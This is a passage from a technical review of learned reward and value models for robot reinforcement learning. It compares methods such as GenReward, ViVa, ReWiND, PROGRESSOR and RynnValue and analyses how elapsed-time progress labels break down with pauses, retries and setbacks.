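Blurry frames are a small problem for TeViR, because the policy learns from its own attempts and can make up for an inexact reference. Wrong content is much worse, and a single wrong frame out of eight cut success at closing a window by 40 percentage points. The method also needed hand-set camera weights and a similarity threshold for each simulated task.

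On a real arm, policies trained with a variant of TeViR that includes a sparse reward reached 100% success on two tasks, compared with 65% and 90% for policies trained on the sparse reward alone. The sparse reward came from a trained image classifier, and people intervened during training in both conditions. The paper's introduction describes this 29% gain (100% against an average of 77.5%) as achieved without environmental rewards, but the classifier did give the robot a success signal.

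### Starting from a large video generator

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) introduced GenReward in *Goal-Driven Reward by Video Diffusion Models for Reinforcement Learning*. The method takes CogVideoX, a video generator pretrained on a large general video collection, fine-tunes it on robot videos, and uses it to generate a goal video. The first reward compares compressed versions of this video and the policy's recent frames by cosine similarity. For the second reward, CLIP picks the generated frame that best matches the instruction, and another network estimates how likely the robot is to reach that frame from its current state and action.

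GenReward adds both terms to the environment's reward. In the main tests, this was Meta-World's hand-written dense reward, which a robot outside a simulator lacks. The average return rose from 398 to 822 on a bin-picking task and from 154 to 814 on placing an object on a shelf.

It isn't clear that the generated videos caused these gains. The method computes its rewards only every 128 steps, about twice in an episode of 256 steps. With the published weight of 0.01, the video similarity can add at most about 0.02 to an episode's return, which runs into the hundreds. Removing the video similarity still lowered performance. When Wang and colleagues used faulty videos in which objects teleport, the return on a pick-and-place task was 574, compared with 454 for the dense reward alone and 796 for GenReward with normal videos. GenReward therefore kept more than a third of its gain with the faulty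 videos.

The content of the video mattered more on a simulated walking task, where the generator was not fine-tuned. The task reward alone gave a return of 640. Adding GenReward raised it to 663 with a random goal frame and to 782 with one chosen by CLIP. Taking goals from a real video instead of a generated one gave 784, which is about the same.

### What likelihood measures

A video model's likelihood measures how typical a video is of the model's training set. VIPER's training set contained only experts who finished the task, so a typical video also showed competent behavior, and much of the reward's usefulness came from that choice of videos. For a similar reason, Liang and colleagues exclude a video generator from the reward models in their survey unless some part of it judges the task. They argue that predicted observations show what is probable or feasible, not whether the robot completed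 the task.

Suppose a gripper slips off a microwave handle but continues smoothly through the arc it would have taken with the door. The frame in which it loses the handle is improbable, so the reward drops somewhat. After that, the model's short history shows an arm moving beside a closed door, and the most probable continuation may well be that the arm keeps moving and the door stays closed. VIPER's robot-arm model used only a few past frames, so the reward could recover even though the door never opens.

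Pretraining on internet video exposes the model to clocks, shadows and passers-by, which should reduce failures like the one in Pong. But it also widens the range of videos that the model rates as probable. The microwave stays shut in most kitchen footage, so a video in which its door never opens is very probable. Giving the model an instruction narrows the range again, but only as far as the model has learned to connect the instruction with the outcome.

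*LikePhys* (Yuan, Pizzati and colleagues, 2025) also provides direct evidence that likelihoods from such models are insensitive to how objects behave. It tested 12 pretrained models on pairs of rendered videos that look alike except that one breaks a law of physics, for example with a ball that bounces too high. A model was wrong on a pair if it assigned the higher likelihood to the video that breaks the law. The test used each model's error in removing added noise as a stand-in for likelihood. Random guessing would be wrong half the time. CogVideoX-5B, from the same family as GenReward's generator, was wrong on 49.8% of pairs, and the best model on 43.6%.

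The averages hide large differences between scenarios. CogVideoX-5B rated the impossible version of a waving cloth as more likely 81% of the time, but got moving shadows right in most cases. Yuan and colleagues found that larger models tended to do better. A real robot can't break the laws of physics, so a reward model won't encounter such videos outside a simulator. But it does have to distinguish a gripper pulling a door from one only moving alongside it, and a likelihood that barely changes when an object teleports is a poor basis for that.

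### Turning the generator into a value function

The internal features of these models contain more information about physics than their likelihoods do. Tang, Zhong and Ding (2026), in *Seeking Physics in Diffusion Noise*, found that physically plausible and implausible videos are partly separable in the middle layers of pretrained video models, even when the input is very noisy. They trained a small classifier on those features and used it to select better videos during generation. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) also finds this signal in the middle layers. These results suggest training a new output on the generator's internal features, using labels for the quantity the robot needs.

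*ViVa* (Lv, Li and colleagues, 2026) turns Wan2.2, a pretrained video generator, into a value function for a robot. It is a different method from the ViVa of Dashora and colleagues, which learns its value function from Ego4D. The newer ViVa is trained on robot recordings labeled as successes or failures. Its training target is the fraction of the episode that remains, plus 1 if the episode failed, so halfway through it is 0.5 for a success and 1.5 for a failure. The labels explicitly distinguish successful attempts from failed ones, which a likelihood does not.

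The network treats the value as if it were a frame of video. Its input is images from three cameras and the robot's joint readings, to which Lv and colleagues append two frames of noise. The network turns one of the noise frames into the joint readings 50 steps later, and the other into a frame in which every entry is the same number, the value. It doesn't generate pictures of the future, because training it to do so made the value estimates worse.

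Lv and colleagues compared ViVa with a VLM-based value model on recordings where people had marked the moments when the robot completed a stage or made an error. A model detects such a moment if its value moves in the right direction, so guessing would succeed about half the time.

| Task | Moments | VLM value model | ViVa | ViVa without pretrained weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Folding a shirt | Stages completed | 40.7% | 99.0% | 77.0% |
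| | Errors | 50.0% | 100% | 50.0% |
| Packing a box | Stages completed | 76.5% | 73.3% | 52.3% |
| | Errors | 50.6% | 61.2% | 52.4% |
| Tidying a paper roll | Stages completed | 70.4% | 76.2% | 48.9% |
| | Errors | 66.7% | 77.8% | 66.7% |

Pretraining on video improved all of these figures. The advantage over the VLM is less clearly due to video, because ViVa also uses the joint readings. A version without the joint readings, which predicted only the value, did worse than the VLM on the paper roll, detecting 65.1% of completed stages and 44.4% of errors. The error detection rates for shirt folding are all 0%, 50% or 100% across the paper's many variants, which suggests there were very few errors to detect.

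The value model then guided reinforcement learning on a real two-armed robot. Average success over the three tasks was 80% with ViVa and 63.3% with the VLM. The success rate on each task is a multiple of 10%, so there may have been only 10 trials per task. In that case the totals are 24 and 19 successes out of 30, and chance could produce that gap.

Both value models learned from about 20 hours of demonstrations and several hundred of the robot's own attempts at these tasks, so the result is evidence about learning from robot data. Human video could have contributed only through Wan2.2's pretraining. The ablation removes all of that pretraining, so it can't separate what the model learned from videos of people handling objects from what it learned from other footage.

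## Does elapsed time measure progress, and what can replace it?

HOLD, VIP and many later models learn from the number of frames left in a video, which they treat as a distance to the goal. *TimeRewarder* (Liu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) shows that this is exactly right if actions have predictable results and the person takes the shortest route. People filmed at home often take longer than necessary, and the frame count then includes time unrelated to the task.

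### What a pause does to the labels

Suppose opening a microwave takes ten steps, but the person demonstrating it stops after the fifth, with a hand on the handle, and spends twenty steps answering a question. Counting back from the open door then overstates the distance to the goal by twenty steps for every frame before the pause.

| Moment | Steps the task still needs | Steps left in the video |
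|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 30 |
| Step 4, hand near the handle | 6 | 26 |
| Step 5, hand on the handle | 5 | 25 when the pause begins, 5 when it ends |
| Step 6, door starts to move | 4 | 4 |
| Step 10, door open | 0 | 0 |

The 21 frames with the hand on the handle look the same but have labels from 25 down to 5. A network minimizes its squared error on these frames by predicting their average, 15, for each one.

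The harm depends on how the robot uses the score. If the reward is the negative distance, as in HOLD, the robot receives too large a penalty at every step before the pause. If the reward is the fall in distance, the extra twenty steps cancel out between neighboring early frames, and the error is concentrated around the pause. The steps into and out of the paused pose earn 11 each, and the other eight earn 1 each.

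VIP's discount shrinks the error in the first label from 20 to about 14, but pauses cause another problem in its loss. When the current and next frames are identical, the exponent is 1 + 0.98d − d = 1 − 0.02d, which stays positive until d reaches its maximum of 50. Every such pair therefore pushes the scene's embedding away from the goal's, however close the person is to finishing.

Averaging over many videos helps if the pauses are scattered. If one person in ten stops for twenty steps at an unpredictable moment, the average time remaining from earlier frames rises by only two steps. Averaging doesn't help when everyone waits at the same point, for example while the food heats.

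Interruptions are common in this footage. *Scaling Egocentric Vision* (2018) reports that participants in EPIC-KITCHENS recorded everything they did in the kitchen and often pursued several goals in parallel. *The N-Body Problem* (2025) also describes cooking, cleaning and storing as interleaved in these recordings. Cutting the video into short captioned actions should remove many interruptions, but a person can still hesitate in the middle of an action.

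Even predicting elapsed time from images is hard over whole activities. In *Is there progress in activity progress prediction?*, de Boer, van Gemert and colleagues (2023) trained five networks to estimate what percentage of an activity was complete at each point in a video. They used three video collections, which showed sports and everyday activities, people cooking breakfast, and gallbladder surgery. They compared the networks with a rule that ignores the image and outputs the average progress of the training videos at the same frame number. No network beat this rule except on the surgery videos, and there the gain was slight. On the other two collections, networks with a memory generally did as well or better when random noise replaced the images, because they could still count frames. They could use visual information in artificial videos of a progress bar, so the footage was at least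 part of the problem. The networks were small by current standards, and a modern VLM might do better.

### Retries, retreats and lost progress

A pause only stretches the time scale. Other common events can make the label point in the wrong direction.

Suppose a robot's grip on the handle slips and it pulls back to try again. Liang and colleagues point out that the type of score determines whether this retreat is rewarded. A score based on distance to a goal image can penalize the retreat, even if it is the right move. A score trained on elapsed time can reward it, whether or not it is useful. A model that first writes out the remaining steps can reward it if those steps include regrasping.

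One image can also belong to two stages of a task. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a hand reaching toward a drawer, four steps from the end, looks the same as when it withdraws after placing an object inside, one step from the end. A model given single frames learns to predict the average, 2.5 steps. Several recent frames would distinguish the two moments, and Liu and colleagues propose this extension for tasks with frequent back-and-forth motion, where their method is weak.

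Sometimes a step undoes earlier work. In *UR-VC*, Zhao, Shi and colleagues (2026) examined recordings of a two-armed robot flattening and folding clothes. In one, the robot's grasp slips and a garment it had already smoothed becomes wrinkled again, but the usual progress label, the frame number t divided by the total number of frames T, keeps rising. This label rises by H/T over any H frames, so any 30 frames of a 600-frame recording count as 5% progress, whether the robot smoothed the cloth or crumpled it.

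Finally, the camera may keep running after the task is over. If the door is fully open at frame 60 of a 90-frame clip, the label t/T is only 67% when the task is finished, then rises to 100% while the person stands still. HOLD subtracts its estimate at the goal to reduce this error, but the labels it learned from are still wrong.

### Correcting the labels

Zhao and colleagues correct the time labels before training on them. For each frame, their method searches the other recordings of the same task for similar-looking frames, takes at most one from each recording, and averages their labels. If a half-folded shirt appears at 0.60 in a slow recording and at 0.40, 0.45 and 0.50 in three others, the frame in the slow recording is relabeled 0.45. The method only uses matches whose labels are within 0.3 of the original, so no correction can exceed 0.3.

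In 150 recordings of one folding task, 13.4% of frames had a corrected label that fell noticeably over the next 1.7 seconds, approximately. This is the method's own estimate, because nobody had measured the true progress. Robot policies trained with the corrected labels showed what Zhao and colleagues call a positive trend in success. The correction doesn't need action data, so it could in principle work on human video, but home videos vary far more than these recordings. The correction also can't remove a delay that occurs at the same point in every recording.

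*SARM* (2025) requires more human labor for long robot tasks such as folding a T-shirt. People mark where each stage begins and ends, and progress rises linearly with time only within a stage. Two robots that have just finished flattening the shirt then get the same label, even if one took three times as long. A pause still distorts the labels within the stage where it occurs.

### Predicting a distribution: PROGRESSOR

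Ayalew, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *PROGRESSOR*, keep time as the training signal but let the network express uncertainty. It receives an initial frame i, a current frame j and a goal frame g from one video. The target is a bell curve whose center is the share of the way covered,

(j − i) / (g − i).

The curve's width is 1/(g − i), or a small fixed minimum if that is larger. The network outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and training reduces the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two curves. The reward is

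r = μ − 0.4 · H, with H = ½ ln(2πeσ²),

where the entropy H grows with σ.

In the microwave example, the frames with the hand on the handle have targets between 0.17 and 0.83, so the best fit is a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of about 0.2. The reward is 0.57, compared with 1.13 for a pose that people always reach halfway through, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The uncertainty penalty therefore lowers the reward during the pause, but it can outweigh progress. A scene only 10% of the way through would get 0.73, more than the pause, if its standard deviation were 0.05. A single bell curve also can't represent "either 20% or 80%", as the hand at the drawer requires. Ayalew and colleagues acknowledge that the method is unsuitable for cyclic tasks because it assumes steady progress and a single peak.

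They trained two separate versions. The human-video version learned from about 1.29 million EPIC-KITCHENS frames. Its target mean was −1 when the current frame came from a different video. This version stayed fixed while its scores were used to weight demonstrations for a real arm. The simulation version learned from 100 successful robot episodes per task and kept training during reinforcement learning.

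That further training, called *push-back*, lowers the scores of scenes that never occur in successful videos. For each frame from the robot's own attempts, the network is trained toward 0.9 times its current estimate, so a score of 0.60 moves toward 0.54, then 0.49, and so on. Continued training on the successful videos helps maintain the scores of scenes that appear in them, so the scores that fall are mainly those of unfamiliar scenes.

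Push-back helped considerably on harder simulated tasks such as opening a door. But it also lowers the scores of successful attempts, because it treats everything the robot does as inferior. Ayalew and colleagues suspect this is why returns on a simple reaching task peaked early and then declined.

### Playing videos backward: ReWiND

Another remedy is to create failures from successful videos. *ReWiND* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) plays a video up to a random frame i and then backward for k frames. The target rises as t/T until frame i and falls at the same rate afterward. In a ten-frame video of a gripper picking up a cup, with i = 6 and k = 3, the network sees frames 1 to 6 followed by 5, 4 and 3, with targets of 0.1 to 0.6 followed by 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3. The result is meant to look like a robot that grasped the cup and then lost it.

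ReWiND learned only from robot data: a few demonstrations of each training task and about 356,000 episodes from Open X-Embodiment. In simulation, its average reward ranked failed, nearly successful and successful attempts closer to the right order with rewinding (rank correlation 0.82) than without it (0.56).

Another of their tests shows that elapsed time can be a misleading measure of progress. ReWiND marks only the first frame's position, because a network that knows every frame's position can predict progress by counting frames. When the developers marked every position, the scores followed time more closely on unseen successful videos (0.85 instead of 0.79) but ranked the attempts less well (0.71 instead of 0.82). RynnValue, a later reward model, shuffles frames in training to discourage such shortcuts.

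A rewound video of a pickup still differs from a real drop. In the rewound video, the gripper lowers the cup to its original place, opens and moves away, leaving the cup upright. When a robot drops a cup from 30 centimeters, the cup lands in about a quarter of a second, perhaps on its side or out of reach, while the empty gripper stays in the air.

The more serious difference is that in a rewound video, a lifted cup never leaves the gripper in mid-air. It comes down only because the arm carries it down, so a network could get every target right, forward and backward, by following the arm alone. In a real drop, the cup falls while the gripper stays high, and such a network would miss the drop. ReWiND acknowledges that some rewound sequences are physically implausible, but argues that this does no harm because the robot will never encounter them. That doesn't address the failures that the robot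 will encounter but that are absent from training.

TimeRewarder has the same limitation, because every frame it trains on comes from a success. It predicts the signed time between two frames, so a pair in reverse order has a negative target. These reversed pairs help, since removing them sharply reduced success on two simulated tasks in which failed grasps are common. TimeRewarder's main training videos were simulated robot demonstrations. In a small test on three tasks, 20 human videos per task gave low success alone, but improved the reward substantially when combined with one simulated demonstration.

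### Learning from real setbacks

Real failures are harder to label, because nobody can say whether a cup on the floor means 10% or 25% progress. Nie, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Event2Reward*, avoid the question by using comparisons. An annotator marks only that the scene after the drop is worse than the scene before it, and worse than the scene after the robot has picked the cup up again. If the model scores those two scenes 0.6 and 0.7 and the required margin is 0.1, the penalty for a score p on the dropped cup is

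max(0, p − 0.6 + 0.1)²,

which is zero once p is at or below 0.5. Similar rules keep scores level during a stall. Time labels from successful recordings set the overall scale. In tests of the two kinds of supervision, policies learned better with both than with either alone.

The reward model Event2Reward was first trained with time labels on about 20,000 hours of robot demonstrations and human manipulation videos, but the annotated setbacks all came from robots.

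Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery*, assign numbers to robot errors instead. During an error, they lower the progress target at the same rate it had been rising, unless that would take it below zero. Suppose progress rises by 0.005 per frame and has reached 0.2 when a 20-frame error begins. The target falls to 0.1, then climbs faster so that it reaches the end of the stage on schedule. The size of the drop is a convention that depends on how long the error lasts. The target falls less for a cup that rolls off the table in 10 frames than for one that wobbles for 40.

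### Rewarding motion instead of time

Verghese and Atkeson (2026), in *Human Preference Modeling Using Visual Motion Prediction Improves Robot Skill Learning*, replace distance to the goal with a model's prediction of how the objects in a scene would move next if a person were doing the task. The robot earns a reward when the objects move that way. A hesitation in a video can distort the reward only around the moment it occurs, because no label depends on the time left until the end.

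For a task such as opening a microwave, they prepare the training data as follows:

1. They retrieve clips from Ego4D and EPIC-KITCHENS whose labels match the task.
2. A detector finds the microwave, a second network outlines it, and a third follows the outline, called a *mask*, through the clip. They trim footage in which the microwave is out of view.
3. A point tracker follows a grid of 32 by 32 points, and the mask separates the points on the microwave from the background.
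4. They subtract the average background motion from the motion of the object's points, which corrects for the wearer's head movements.
5. They remove frames in which no point moves by at least half a pixel.

The network F then learns to predict where each point will be in the next frame:

next positions = F(image, current positions, t/T).

To score a robot's attempt, the same tools track the points in its video. The robot's camera is fixed, so no correction is necessary. Write a for a point's predicted movement and b for its observed movement. The reward for a step is

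r = Σ max(0, (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)),

summed over the points. The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two movements. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and negative if they are opposed. Verghese and Atkeson report that the reward lies between 0 and 1, so their program presumably averages over the points.

For example, if the model predicts that a point on the microwave door will move by (4, 0) pixels and it moves by (3, 4), the cosine is 12 / (4 × 5) = 0.6. If the model predicts (0, 2) for a second point on the door and it moves by (0, −1), the cosine is −1, which the formula replaces with 0. The average for the two points is 0.3. Only direction counts, so the average would be the same if the first point had moved by (0.3, 0.4).

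The method removes much of the embodiment gap from the reward, since the points lie on the door and not on the hand or gripper. It also gives no reward while the arm approaches, because the door isn't moving. The robot therefore starts from a policy trained on 10 demonstrations on the real arm, or 20 in simulation. Reinforcement learning then estimates long-term value from the robot's own attempts. On three real-robot tasks, this reward led to higher success rates than VIP's.

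Replacing negative cosines with zero can reward the robot for rocking the door back and forth, because the backward steps no longer reduce its total. Verghese and Atkeson saw a related problem in testing. Finishing the task ended the episode, so the robot kept handling the objects to collect more reward. They subtracted 1 from every reward. Suppose one arm finishes in 20 steps at 0.8 per step, while another fiddles with the door for 100 steps at 0.4. Without a discount, the subtraction changes their totals from 16 and 40 to −4 and −60, so the arm that finishes now scores higher. As in VIP, every step is penalized, but the penalty depends on the number of steps the robot takes, not on how long a person in a video took, which might include stopping to talk.

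This method needs a new model for each task, whereas VIP uses a single network that accepts any goal image. Each model has 560 million parameters and takes 12 to 48 hours to train on two graphics cards. The method also depends on a chain of detectors and trackers. When Verghese and Atkeson removed the object masks, the reward became noisier and the robot learned more slowly in simulation. The trackers would have almost nothing to follow in a task whose result involves little visible motion, such as switching on a kettle.

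The method also still depends partly on elapsed time, because the network takes t/T as an input. In the microwave video with the pause, the door begins to move at t/T = 0.87, but without the pause it would have begun at 0.6. If an arm pulls the door at 0.6, the network may therefore make a prediction meant for an earlier stage of the task.

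## What do the large reward models of 2025 and 2026 take from human video?

Most large reward models of 2025 and 2026 use one network that accepts any instruction in words, whereas Verghese and Atkeson train a new network for every task. Their developers usually start from a pretrained VLM, which can already connect words with scenes, and *fine-tune* it, meaning that they continue its training on examples of the new job. Most of those examples now come from robot collections, which have grown to hundreds of thousands of recordings and show the kind of body that the model will have to judge. VIP learned from human video alone, but the newer models mix human video with other data, and some leave it out.

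### Models that learn from robots

*RoboReward* (2026) introduces two VLMs trained on real-robot recordings from Open X-Embodiment and RoboArena, a project that compares robot policies. They score a whole attempt from 1 to 5. According to Liang and colleagues, *RoboReward* created some of the poor examples by cutting recordings short or pairing them with the wrong instruction, and the RoboArena recordings supplied natural failures.

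Robometer draws on more than a million recordings from 21 platforms, including failed and mediocre attempts. It predicts progress at each frame, whether the task is complete, and which of two attempts better fulfils the instruction. The last prediction requires training on *preferences*, which are pairs of attempts with a label for the better one.

Robot data also makes it easier to correct the time labels. Feng, Shi and colleagues (2026) built *ProcVLM* from about 400,000 recordings in 30 real-robot and simulated datasets, with no human video. A large VLM divides each recording into steps. Each step gets a share of the total progress based on its duration, with limits to prevent extreme shares for very long or very short steps. Within a step, the label rises as the image changes.

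In the previous section's example, a person opens a microwave in ten steps and pauses for twenty with a hand on the handle. If the VLM divides the video into reaching for the handle (25 steps, including the pause) and pulling the door (5 steps), reaching would account for 83% of the progress by elapsed time. ProcVLM's limits cut this to 62.5%, and the label hardly moves during the pause because the image hardly changes. This works best with a fixed camera. The image from a head-mounted camera changes whenever the wearer looks around, so the label would keep rising during a pause.

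### Models that mix people and robots

*A Vision-Language-Action-Critic Model for Robotic Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced VLAC, a single network that outputs both rewards and robot actions. It learned from more than 3,000 hours of human video, 1,200 hours of public robot data and 15 hours that the team recorded itself. Only the robot recordings can teach it actions, but the human video can help teach it to judge progress, which requires only images and an instruction.

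VLAC compares two images and predicts how much closer to completion the later one is. For frames i and i + k of a video with T frames, the label is

k / (T − i),

which is the share of the remaining time that passes between them. In the 90-frame microwave clip, going from frame 30 to frame 60 uses up half of the remaining time, so the label is 0.5. The label doesn't depend on when the recording began. The formula behaves oddly in reverse, though. Going from frame 60 back to frame 30 gives −1, and going from frame 80 back to frame 20 gives −6.

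Zhai and colleagues assume that every recording shows a successful and efficient execution, which is a strong assumption for 3,000 hours of people. Several rules soften it:

- If two images differ by less than 1% in their pixels, the label is 0. This should catch many pauses, though probably fewer when the camera is on someone's head.
- For judging whether the task is complete, images from the first 80% of a clip count as unfinished and those from the last 5% as finished. Images in between get no label.
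- In 5% of the pairs, the instruction comes from another video and the label is 0, so that the model has to pay attention to the words.

*Robo-Dopamine* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) also predicts the change between two states, but it fixes the problem with backward steps. It still measures forward progress as a share of the remaining distance, but it measures backward progress as a share of the distance already covered. The step from frame 60 back to frame 30 then gives −0.5, and the step from frame 80 back to frame 20 gives −0.75. Labels stay between −1 and 1, and adding up the model's predictions can't push total progress below 0% or above 100%.

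Robo-Dopamine's training set contains about 3,400 hours of video from real robots, simulators and people wearing head-mounted cameras. Annotators marked the boundaries between steps, as in SARM but on a much larger scale, and every step gets an equal share of the progress.

*Large Reward Models*, by Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), uses a smaller proportion of human sources. Of its 24 datasets, 20 are robot collections from Open X-Embodiment, two are simulated, and two show people: EgoDex and HOI4D, which contains first-person videos of people handling objects. Wu and colleagues took a balanced sample but do not report how much came from each source. If every source contributed equally, about a twelfth of the data would be human video.

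Three copies of Qwen3-VL, an open vision-language model with about 8 billion parameters, were fine-tuned. One picks the later of two frames, one estimates progress in steps of 10%, and one judges whether the task is complete. The labels come from elapsed time. Fine-tuning barely changed accuracy at judging completion, which went from 69.2% to 69.4%.

It reduced the average error of the progress estimates from 0.38 to 0.30, which is still large. A model that always answered 50% would have an average error of 0.27 if the test frames were spread evenly over the eleven possible labels, as the training frames were. Whatever human video contributed, the resulting model did not estimate elapsed time accurately, although its scores still helped to improve robot policies.

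According to Liang and colleagues, the World Value Model was also trained on EgoDex. In *World Value Models for Robotic Manipulation*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) replaced the VLM with a world model, a network that has learned to predict how scenes develop. They argue that VLMs have a poor grasp of time because they learn mainly from still images or widely spaced video frames. The progress labels start from elapsed time, but Wang, Li and colleagues repeat or reverse some stretches of video so that the training data also includes examples in which progress stalls or declines.

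EgoDex is unusual among human video datasets because its short recordings of assigned tabletop tasks, about nine seconds each on average, look much like laboratory robot demonstrations apart from the hands. The interruptions common in kitchen footage should be rare in EgoDex, so elapsed time is a safer label for progress there. But EgoDex also lacks much of the variety that made human video attractive.

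### RynnValue

*RynnValue*, by Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) at the Chinese company Alibaba, most clearly continues VIP's idea of temporal distance. It predicts how many seconds remain until the robot completes the instruction. It learns this directly from timestamps, as HOLD did, whereas VIP built up its distance from comparisons of neighboring frames.

Its training set contains more than 7,000 hours of recordings. If a source has labels for individual steps, the developers split its long recordings into shorter clips, each with its own instruction.

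| Source | Recordings | Clips after splitting | Different instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open X-Embodiment, real robots | 693,037 | 693,037 | 180,090 |
| EgoDex, people | 338,234 | 338,234 | 2,038 |
| InternData-A1, simulated robots | 320,905 | 320,905 | 348 |
| AgiBot, real robots | 167,535 | 1,166,042 | 3,741 |
| Six other robot collections | 151,602 | 573,751 | 37,178 |
| Total | 1,671,313 | 3,091,969 | 223,395 |

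Recordings often continue after the task is complete, so each clip has a cutoff that marks completion. The cutoff is the end of the clip by default, but for some datasets the developers set it earlier by a fixed share of the clip or a fixed duration. Every frame after the cutoff has a label of zero seconds. Suppose a 90-frame clip, filmed at 30 frames per second, has its cutoff at frame 60, when the microwave door is open. The label is 1 second at frame 30 and 0 at frames 60 and 75.

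Huang and colleagues argue that percentages are a poor scale for combining datasets, because 10% could mean a third of a second in one video and a minute in another. Seconds mean the same thing in every recording, and the negative of the time remaining can serve as the value, much as in VIP.

However, the number of seconds left also depends on speed. Liang and colleagues point out that a slow but correct execution has more time left than a fast one in the same scene. RynnValue also leaves pauses in its labels. A person may open a microwave in three seconds and a robot in thirty, so the same closed door can have very different labels. The model's input includes a description of the body doing the task, so it can learn separate time scales for people and robots. If it does, the times it learns from people may help little in predicting how long a robot needs.

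The model receives eight images, each followed by a group of *query tokens*, which are placeholders that collect information from the image and the instruction. Two output networks, called *heads*, turn these tokens into time estimates. The absolute head estimates the seconds remaining until completion. The relative head estimates the seconds between one image and the next, giving a negative number if the next image came earlier in the video.

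Each head assigns probabilities to 256 fixed values and outputs their probability-weighted average. Half of the training frames are less than 12 seconds from completion, but the furthest is 636 seconds away. Huang and colleagues therefore placed 119 of the absolute head's 256 values between zero and ten seconds. The model also learns to describe the video and to judge whether it matches the instruction and whether the attempt succeeded. In 10% of the examples, the instruction comes from another recording, and the model has to recognize the mismatch.

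### Keeping the model from counting

RynnValue could also learn to count frames, the shortcut that ReWiND's developers had to prevent. If the images always came in order, two seconds apart, and ended at completion, the correct answers would always be 14, 12, 10 and so on down to 0. RynnValue's training includes three measures against such shortcuts.

The eight images come from random moments, so the gaps between them vary. The network therefore can't estimate progress by treating each image as two seconds closer to completion than the one before.

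In half of the training examples, the images appear in random order, as they do in GVL's prompts. In the other half, the sequence mostly moves forward, but each step has a 30% chance of going backward.

**Isolated value queries.** Without further restrictions, the query tokens for the fifth image could take the estimate being computed for the fourth and subtract a little. Huang and colleagues prevent this in training by letting each group of query tokens use the images and the instruction, but not the other groups.

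When the trained model scores a robot, it receives the images in their true order, and the developers remove the block between the groups. Removing the block improved the ranking of attempts, possibly because the earlier groups contain useful information about how the attempt has gone.

### Ranking attempts by unfamiliar robots

Huang and colleagues tested the model on six robot datasets it wasn't trained on. The datasets contain failed, mediocre and successful attempts at each task, and the model ranks the attempts by how many seconds it predicts remain in the task at the end of each recording. If it classifies a video as not matching the instruction, that attempt goes to the bottom of the ranking.

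The measure is again Kendall's τ, here the share of pairs of attempts that the model ranks correctly minus the share it ranks incorrectly. RynnValue scored 0.704, which means it ranked about 85% of the pairs correctly if there were no ties. Robometer scored 0.655 with preference training and 0.292 when it learned only from progress labels.

| Model | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|
| RynnValue | 0.704 |
| Evenly spaced output values | 0.675 |
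| Percentages instead of seconds | 0.667 |
| No language outputs | 0.622 |
| Value queries not isolated in training | 0.611 |
| No relative head | 0.578 |
| Images at regular intervals | 0.207 |
| Images never shuffled | 0.159 |
| Robometer, progress and preferences | 0.655 |
| Robometer, progress only | 0.292 |

Most of the advantage that Huang and colleagues' model has over the progress-only Robometer probably comes from preventing shortcuts, or from other differences between the two models, such as their training data. Huang and colleagues see the result as evidence that temporal distance is a better training target than percentage progress, but in their ablations the switch to seconds made a difference of less than 0.04, while shuffling and irregular sampling each made a difference of about 0.5. With percentages in place of seconds, the model still scored 0.667, more than twice Robometer's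 score, and this version did better than the standard one on three of the six datasets.

The ranking also depends only on the estimate at the end of each attempt. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that it can't show whether RynnValue would detect a hand slipping off the handle halfway through. RynnValue's scores did help policies more than Robometer's when used as a shaping reward on real robots.

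### No test isolates the human video

EgoDex supplies about a fifth of RynnValue's recordings but less than 1% of its instructions. A scaling experiment suggests that this difference matters. Huang and colleagues trained some versions on a fraction of the recordings for every task, and others on all the recordings for a fraction of the tasks. They measured the error in predicted seconds on unfamiliar tasks. Adding recordings of the same tasks soon stopped helping, whereas adding tasks kept reducing the error. If the number of instructions is a fair measure of task variety, EgoDex mostly adds more recordings of the same tasks, which helped less in this experiment. It could still help by showing unfamiliar objects, viewpoints and ways of handling things.

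None of the RynnValue experiments removes EgoDex, so they don't show whether the human video helps or hurts. Wu and colleagues also didn't test a version of their models without the human datasets. In their survey of egocentric video, Wang and colleagues include studies that mix human and robot data, but warn that the gains may not come from the human video.

Comparing different models doesn't answer the question either. VLAC, trained on more than 3,000 hours of human video, scored 0.05 to 0.08 on the ranking test, depending on model size. RoboReward, trained on robot recordings, scored 0.47 to 0.50. But RoboReward learned to grade whole attempts, which is close to what the test measures, while VLAC learned to compare two moments within one attempt. Their training labels also differ.

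Even when the fine-tuning data contains no human video, the VLM has almost certainly been pretrained on many pictures of people handling objects. Wu and colleagues' starting model, for instance, already judged completion about as well as the finished one.

The earlier, smaller experiments with DVD and V-PTR did compare training with and without human video, and the video helped on most tasks. Both teams had little robot data for the tasks they tested, which is when additional video is most likely to help. RynnValue has more than 1.3 million robot recordings, real and simulated, so those results may not carry over to it.

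## How well have these rewards worked on real robots?

On physical robots, VIP's reward helped in one test and hurt performance in another. Policies became much more successful when Ma and colleagues used the reward to decide how strongly a robot should imitate each recorded step. But when Verghese and Atkeson had a robot practice with the same reward, it usually performed worse afterward than before. Three other systems have used human video on real robots in different ways, and all three also learned from robot data.

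| System and study | Training data | Robot | What the learned model did | Robot demonstrations per task | Trials per success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VIP, Ma and colleagues | People only | Franka arm | Weighted recorded steps for imitation | 20 (for one task, 10 plus 20 failures) | 10 |
| Motion prediction reward and VIP, Verghese and Atkeson | People only | Franka arm | Rewarded the robot's own attempts | 10 | 60, over three training runs |
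| V-PTR, Bhateja and colleagues | People, then robots | WidowX arm | Gave the robot's value function its starting weights | 10 | 12 |
| DVD, Chen and colleagues | People and robots | WidowX arm | Ranked planned movements | None in the test scene | 20 |
| RynnValue, Huang and colleagues | Mostly robots, some people | Two Franka arms | Added a shaping term to a human success label | About 100 | 20 |

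### Weighting recorded steps

In the test by Ma and colleagues, the arm had to close a drawer, push a bottle to a line, put a toy watermelon on a plate and fold a towel. Each demonstration lasted 50 steps, or two seconds, and the objects started in different places each time. The goal embedding was the average over the last frames of all the demonstrations, so nobody had to photograph a goal.

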